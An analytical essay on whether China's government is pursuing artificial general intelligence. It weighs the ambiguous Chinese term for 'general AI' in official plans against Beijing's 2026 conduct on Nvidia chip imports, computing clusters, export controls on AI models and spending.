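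Local governments, by contrast, have mostly used the term for ordinary support to developers of large models, and local researchers have used it similarly. *基于ChatGPT的通用人工智能发展情况及对广东的启示* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper advising Guangdong province, describes the companies and technology around ChatGPT as a "general AI" ecosystem. The lead author works at a provincial science information institute, so a Guangdong official that year probably understood the term in close to the same way.

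At the national level, Chan mentions a January 2026 report on AI development by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry. He says it discusses AGI explicitly, but he does not quote a definition from it. The report is evidence that the ministry's advisers discuss AGI, but it is weaker evidence of what the drafters of the Five-Year Plan meant by the Chinese term two months later.

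Chan uses the report to argue that Beijing is not hiding an AGI programme, since official bodies discuss AGI openly. His other examples are the Politburo's 2023 statement, the People's Daily explainer and the local measures. But earlier in the same article, he argues that these texts are probably about general-purpose AI. If so, they are not evidence that Beijing is open about AGI. The translator of the PLA Daily article criticises Johnson for relying on official uses of the term without dealing properly with its ambiguity, and thinks much of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better.

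### Which reading fits the central documents

The State Council's 2017 AI plan predates large language models like ChatGPT, so it cannot have used the term for them. In its phrase about the mathematical models and theories of data-driven general AI, "general AI" could mean either AI that is not confined to one task or AGI. Both were reasonable subjects for basic research.

This passage came up in March 2026, when the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* drew attention to the half-sentence in the new plan. A reader replied that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and linked to an article whose title says the 2017 plan did not make AGI a goal. The reader found the article's case for translating the term as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" compelling, and added that even the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not necessarily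 mean AI that is better than people at everything.

The post's writer accepted that this changed things, but later pointed out that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan and so committed fewer resources. The reader then took a more cautious position, saying that the term was "genuinely ambiguous" and that the linked article itself suggested it could refer to something like AGI.

That denial is right whichever translation is better, because the 2017 plan only lists the term among research topics. Listing a topic does not make it a goal, even if the term meant AGI in the fullest sense. The lack of a goal also does not show that the term meant only general-purpose AI.

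The Politburo's 2023 sentence probably referred to ChatGPT and the more capable systems that people expected to follow it. That would explain the timing and the mixed definition in People's Daily. The leaders may not have needed to decide whether they meant a better chatbot or a machine with human abilities, because they asked only for attention, a good environment for innovation and caution about risks.

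In the Five-Year Plan, the term probably refers to a kind of AI that did not yet exist and would be more general than current large models. The plan mentions general AI in half a sentence, and the next sentence covers developing general-purpose large models as a separate item. Chinese companies were also already selling such models in 2026, so it would have been odd for the drafters to call for exploring paths towards them. The likely meaning is close to AGI, though the drafters did not say whether the AI had to match people.

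"AGI" is a defensible translation of the 2026 phrase, as long as the reader does not assume a precise human-level standard, but it is a riskier translation of the 2023 phrase. Chan's general-purpose reading therefore fits the 2026 phrase less well than the 2023 one. This does little to support Johnson's argument, because even a clear reference to AGI would be only a call to explore.

### The "super intelligence" dialogue

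A different naming problem arose after Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. In a fact sheet published on 25 September, the White House said the two countries had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for "SI incidents".

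The Hong Kong China News Agency reported that China's list of outcomes included the same dialogue and channel, but used the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能, for both. When a journalist asked about the difference on 26 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. In the full answer, which CCTV published, the spokesperson added that AI was still developing and that the parties could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus" (寻求共识).

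In its answer, the ministry neither confirmed nor openly denied that China had agreed to the new name. But it described the wording as the American side's and consensus as still to be sought, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's account. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) took the same position in English.

So the Chinese government kept its own vocabulary even for a joint project, and avoided an argument by letting the Americans keep theirs. This makes it slightly less likely that the drafters of the Five-Year Plan adopted a foreign term without thinking. But it doesn't show what they meant by 通用人工智能, because neither government used that term for the dialogue.

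The White House was using "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so China could reject the term without taking any view on how capable AI will become. The ministry's answer therefore does not show that Beijing dismisses superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far more capable than people. Chinese officials could also be using "general AI" as an ambitious term for technology that already exists, as the official American text did with "super intelligence".

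### What would settle the meaning

An official definition would be the simplest way to settle the question. After the 2021 Five-Year Plan, the NDRC, China's planning ministry, published short explanations of many of the plan's terms. An entry on general AI for the 2026 plan would be much stronger evidence than a newspaper article, because the NDRC helps draft the plan and oversees its execution.

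A national technical standard would be even more useful if it included a test. The 2022 international standard on AI vocabulary defines general AI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily, and notes that many people use "AGI" for one that can do everything a person can. A Chinese standard that used only the broad definition would favour Chan's reading, while one that required human-level performance would favour Hannas and Chang's.

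Zhu and his colleagues have already proposed a test. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the definition of AGI is unsettled and proposes judging a system by its abilities and values as it deals with objects and people in a changing environment. It divides progress towards AGI into five levels. If the government adopted something like this, a funding notice could specify a level, making clear whether the state was paying for a versatile assistant or something like a human mind. The benchmarks in the industry ministry's 2023 competition were an easier kind of test.

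Chinese computer scientists had not agreed on a definition of the term by August 2026, when the China Computer Federation's magazine published *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*. The article reviews several competing definitions and argues that China's main aim should be "trustworthy and usable AI" rather than AGI. A ministry defining the term would have to choose between these definitions, and its choice would affect which institutes and companies could apply for funding.

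## Whether chips, computing power and money point to a state AGI programme

A government racing to build AGI would have to behave differently from one that was not, whatever its documents called the goal. In February 2026 Chan proposed three signs to watch: whether Beijing lets in every advanced American chip it can get, whether it takes control of the country's computing power, and whether it stops companies from giving away their best models. None pointed to a race at the time, but Chan wrote that a sudden change would deserve notice. By December Beijing was still limiting chip imports and was not known to have taken over any company's data centres. But it had begun to set up export controls that would let it keep Chinese models in the country.

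### The chips in Hong Kong

Companies train large models on specialised processors, and most of the best ones come from the American company Nvidia. A laboratory with more of them can train a larger model or try more ideas at once, so a government trying to build AGI quickly would import as many as it could. Nvidia's H200 is a test case because Chinese chips do not yet match some of its abilities, even though Nvidia has newer chips.

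The United States barred exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China until Trump agreed in 2025 to let approved customers buy it. Washington eased its licensing rules in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. After that, Beijing was the main obstacle. In July Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

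By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The H200 chips in storage in Hong Kong could provide about 20 times the computing power projected for all of Wuhan's computing centres in 2025, if the projection uses a precision common in training. Hannas and colleagues give the Wuhan projection as 30 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and an H200 can do about a thousandth of that at this precision.

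Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with American export rules. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter, and Kress did not explain the halt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

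This is hard to reconcile with an all-out race and is the best evidence for Chan's view, but it is compatible with a slower pursuit of AGI. Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model) and save the H200s for training, which matters most for building more capable systems. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that the aim was to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. A government that wanted AGI in ten or fifteen years might well protect its own chipmakers now, since Washington could cut off the supply of H200s at any time.

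Chinese companies can also train models remotely on chips outside the mainland, which adds to the computing power available to them. But this access is insecure. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) noted that Washington was tightening its rules on overseas computing in November. A government running an AGI programme would probably not want to depend on machines in other countries.

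### Pooling computing power

A programme like "Two Bombs, One Satellite" would put many of the best chips under one organisation and give its researchers priority in using them. China's national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网络) instead sends work to data centres with spare capacity, as would the network Kou Gang proposed in 2023. Chan cites Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, who describes it as a long-term project to make better use of scattered resources. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum on the Five-Year Plan, sees it as a response to American export controls. The state can do little more to speed up Chinese chip development, but it can make sure existing chips are used.

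Such a network is not much help in training a frontier model, because thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Chips in one building can do this in microseconds, but a signal takes about 7.5 milliseconds to travel 1,500 kilometres through optical fibre. Engineers can train across several sites by exchanging results less often, but this is harder, and they usually prefer one large cluster. The network is better suited to running finished models or many small, separate jobs, but it has had trouble even with these. In July 2025 Sinolytics found that mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and inefficient institutions were holding it back.

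The very large clusters in the Five-Year Plan are much closer to what an AGI programme would need, and the State Council's June call to build them faster fits Johnson's prediction. But Xinhua reported that the same passage of the State Council's call also asked for support for companies' own research, and neither the plan nor the call reserves the clusters for a state laboratory.

Other parts of the plan would spread computing power more widely. Paul Triolo points out in the DigiChina forum that the plan supports leasing computing power and lowering costs for small and medium-sized firms. A government saving its chips for AGI would not try to make them cheaper for small firms to rent. It is unclear who will get to use the new clusters, and on what terms.

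### Open and closed models

Chan's remaining sign concerns a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run and adapt the model, so Beijing would be unlikely to let foreigners download the weights of China's best models if it expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage.

This area has changed the most since February. In July regulators held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the talks covered open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that foreigners might lose the right to download top models but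 could still use them online.

That same month, leaders of Chinese AI laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The report suggests the consensus for open models may be less durable than these leaders believe.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. They include technologies for large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries took comments until 15 November, but China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately. The draft treats different kinds of export very differently:

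| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export technology for AI-driven malicious code | Banned |
| Export a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Needs a licence |
| Install it on the company's own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, but may qualify for automatic approval |
| Release restricted technology as open source | Needs a licence, which is close to automatic |
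| Let foreigners use a restricted model through a website or app | Outside the controls |

Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reports the ban on models trained on core data, and Xinhua's report on the draft describes most of the other rules. The ministries also exempted technology that is already public. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* quotes the commerce ministry's assurance that companies could still freely export the vast majority of AI technologies.

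Six days later an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The account told AI companies to carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Beijing did not use its new powers to stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although it was then the strongest Chinese open model and so the most obvious one to block.

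Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). This need not reflect state policy, because Alibaba sells access to its models and giving away the best one makes that harder. Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum that the Five-Year Plan leaves companies free to close their models. Charles Sun of Yale also explains DeepSeek's openness commercially, as a sensible way to compete when computing power is scarce. Companies' decisions to open or close their models are therefore weaker evidence of Beijing's aims than the export rules are.

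The rules look more like protection against misuse and leaks than preparation for a race. The commerce ministry says it is worried about attacks on critical infrastructure and the spread of technology that people cannot control. According to Trivium China, Beijing has watched Washington work with American companies to limit access to dangerous models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and wants to be able to do the same.

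But the ministry can stop granting these automatic licences. Once the list takes effect, Beijing could close China's best models by administrative decision, probably within days. This power suits a leadership that has not made up its mind, and it is the strongest evidence in Beijing's conduct for Costigan and Schaefer's view.

### Money

Chan did not include spending among the signs, though a crash programme would need a lot of it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of this pays for data centres and chips, although Amazon's share also covers things like warehouses.

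The available Chinese figures are less complete, so the table sets them beside American spending only as a guide to scale.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four American companies | Up to $740 billion | 2026, planned |
| Capital spending by the four American companies | About $410 billion | 2025 |
| Alibaba's pledge for AI and cloud computing | At least $53 billion | Three years from 2025 |
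| Order for weaker Nvidia cards by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | More than $35 billion | 2026, at list price |
| China's national AI industry fund | About $8 billion | Set up in 2025, to invest over many years |
| Science foundation and Shanghai grants that name general AI | Less than $5 million | 2024 and 2025 |

In 2025 the American companies spent about as much in an average week as the national AI fund has in total. Alibaba's three-year pledge, which it later said it would increase, is about an eighth of what the American companies spent that year. The order for Nvidia cards is large by Chinese standards, but even if the three companies paid for all of it in 2026, it would equal less than 5% of what the American companies plan to spend that year.

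Such totals leave out some state support. Sun reports that energy subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese-made processors. He also reports that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% advantage when government buyers compare bids. The newsletter AI Proem mentions vouchers for computing power. State banks are also lending more. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) by the end of 2025, Triolo writes, though many of those firms have nothing to do with AI.

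Almost none of this money is specifically for AGI. The government pays for electricity only at data centres that run Chinese processors, so its aim is independence from Nvidia, even if that makes training slower. The Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" for self-reliance without explaining them, but Trivium China lists the target fields as chips, machine tools, instruments, software, materials and biomanufacturing. Trivium also finds no call for massive new subsidy programmes in any of the 2026 Two Sessions documents.

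The last row of the table certainly understates state spending on AGI, because it leaves out BIGAI's budget and the subsidies in Anhui. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be below $500 million. Companies such as DeepSeek may spend much more on AGI, but that money comes from their own investors.

### Shortage or choice

A supporter of Johnson's view could reply that China spends less and shares out its chips because it has too few of them. This argument has considerable merit. In June 2025 Chan himself described Chinese computing capacity as far behind America's, and companies cannot spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that nobody will sell them. They are looking for ways around the shortage, and DeepSeek has reportedly begun to design its own inference chip (Human Rights in China [HRIC], 2026).

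Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own decision. The United States had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Nvidia had delivered the chips to Hong Kong, and Chinese companies were willing to pay, but Beijing refused most of the chips.

Shortage also does not explain how Beijing divided the chips it did let in. Several companies received about 10,000 each. A leadership set on reaching AGI first would have needed to concentrate its chips, especially when they were scarce. If it approved 200,000, for example, it could have given 150,000 to one laboratory and left the others to share the rest.

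Dividing chips among competing companies could itself be a kind of AGI strategy. China's best models have come from such companies, and Beijing might think that ten rivals with 10,000 chips each are more likely to succeed than one favoured institute with 100,000. From the outside, that strategy would look just like ordinary industrial policy.

### What a three-month gap implies

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI found in October that open models were six to seven months behind.

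Raschka's figure probably understates the gap between the two countries' laboratories, because the leading American ones have stronger models that they have not released. Some of the closeness may also come from distillation. A finished model's test score also doesn't measure how many users its maker can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run, which are the things a chip shortage hurts most.

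Private Chinese companies have come close to the frontier with much less money and no known state AGI programme, so their success is poor evidence that a hidden programme exists. It also gives Beijing less reason to start one, since taking researchers and chips away from Moonshot or DeepSeek could easily slow them down. If these companies fell two years behind the frontier, a national effort would look much more attractive.

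### Whether a programme could be secret

China has kept work of this importance secret before. In the 1950s and 1960s its nuclear and missile scientists worked under code names at remote sites in the north-west, and the state published no plan for their work. The physicist Wang Ganchang, who helped develop China's first atomic bomb, lived under a false name for 17 years.

Foreign governments still learned a good deal about China's nuclear weapons programme. In August 1964 American intelligence analysts concluded from satellite photographs that a facility at Lop Nur in Xinjiang was a nuclear test site that could be ready within about two months. But they thought China would not have enough nuclear material for a test so soon. China exploded its first bomb there on 16 October. Foreign governments could easily make the same mistake with an AGI programme, finding its facilities but misjudging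 its progress.

A large data centre would be as hard to hide as the test site, but its purpose would be harder to identify. If each H200 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 100,000 of them would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a fair-sized town. Satellite images could show the building and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside were training an AGI or running a video recommendation system.

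"Made in China 2025", the State Council's 2015 plan to strengthen ten advanced industries, is a more recent and less dramatic precedent. After the plan became one of Washington's main complaints in the 2018 trade war, the premier left it out of the March 2019 Government Work Report, but state support for the same industries continued. Beijing has a similar reason to keep quiet about AGI, since Chan notes that American fear of losing a race to AGI became a key argument for restricting chip sales.

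But Beijing dropped the name "Made in China 2025" only after it had told every ministry and province what to do. It has never published an AGI plan that it could continue under another name. It also isn't treating the term as dangerous. The drafters of the Five-Year Plan added general AI in 2026, when American suspicion was at least as strong as in 2018, and Chan points out that company founders still talk about AGI in public.

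The most useful signs to look for are changes in what people and companies do. An all-out programme would need hundreds of leading researchers, most of whom now work for companies or universities and publish papers. If many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing within a few months, their colleagues would notice. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that in May Chinese agencies began to require approval for foreign travel by top AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. These staff were still at their companies. A government with a secret programme would restrict travel in this way, but so would one that only wanted to stop rivals from hiring its engineers or learning trade secrets.

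Diverting chips to a state programme would also have visible effects. Companies that lost 100,000 good processors would probably delay new models or turn away cloud customers, and Z.ai and MiniMax, now publicly listed, would have to explain weak results to investors. Instead, Moonshot has stayed within a few months of the leading American companies.

A secret programme large enough to use much of China's best computing power is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible. A few hundred researchers with several thousand chips could work inside the army, or in the unpublished part of the national AI programme, without causing any shortage elsewhere. Such a programme would show that someone in the state wanted AGI, but at that size it could hardly be a serious attempt to build it before American companies do.

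### What would favour each view

Several things could happen in the next year or two that would help to decide between the three explanations.

| Observation | View it would favour |
|---|---|
| Beijing keeps refusing American chips even as Chinese models fall well behind | Beijing wants AI in use, not AGI |
| The new very large clusters mostly run applications for industry and government | Beijing wants AI in use, not AGI |
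| One laboratory gets first claim on a very large cluster, with AGI as its task | The state is pursuing AGI |
| Leading researchers leave several companies at once and stop publishing | The state is pursuing AGI |
| Central money for work defined as AGI rises from millions of dollars to billions | The state is pursuing AGI |
| A central body reviews the local AGI programmes and reports on what to do next | Beijing is keeping its options open |
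| Beijing abruptly changes its rules on chips or open models after an American breakthrough | Beijing is keeping its options open |

The final export list will probably come before any of these. If the ministries keep near-automatic approval for open-source releases, that will support Chan's reading. If they remove it, the reason will matter. A ban that followed a major cyberattack with a Chinese model would mostly be about security. But if a ban covered only the most general models and came with new computing power for their developers, it would be much harder to explain unless the state were pursuing AGI.
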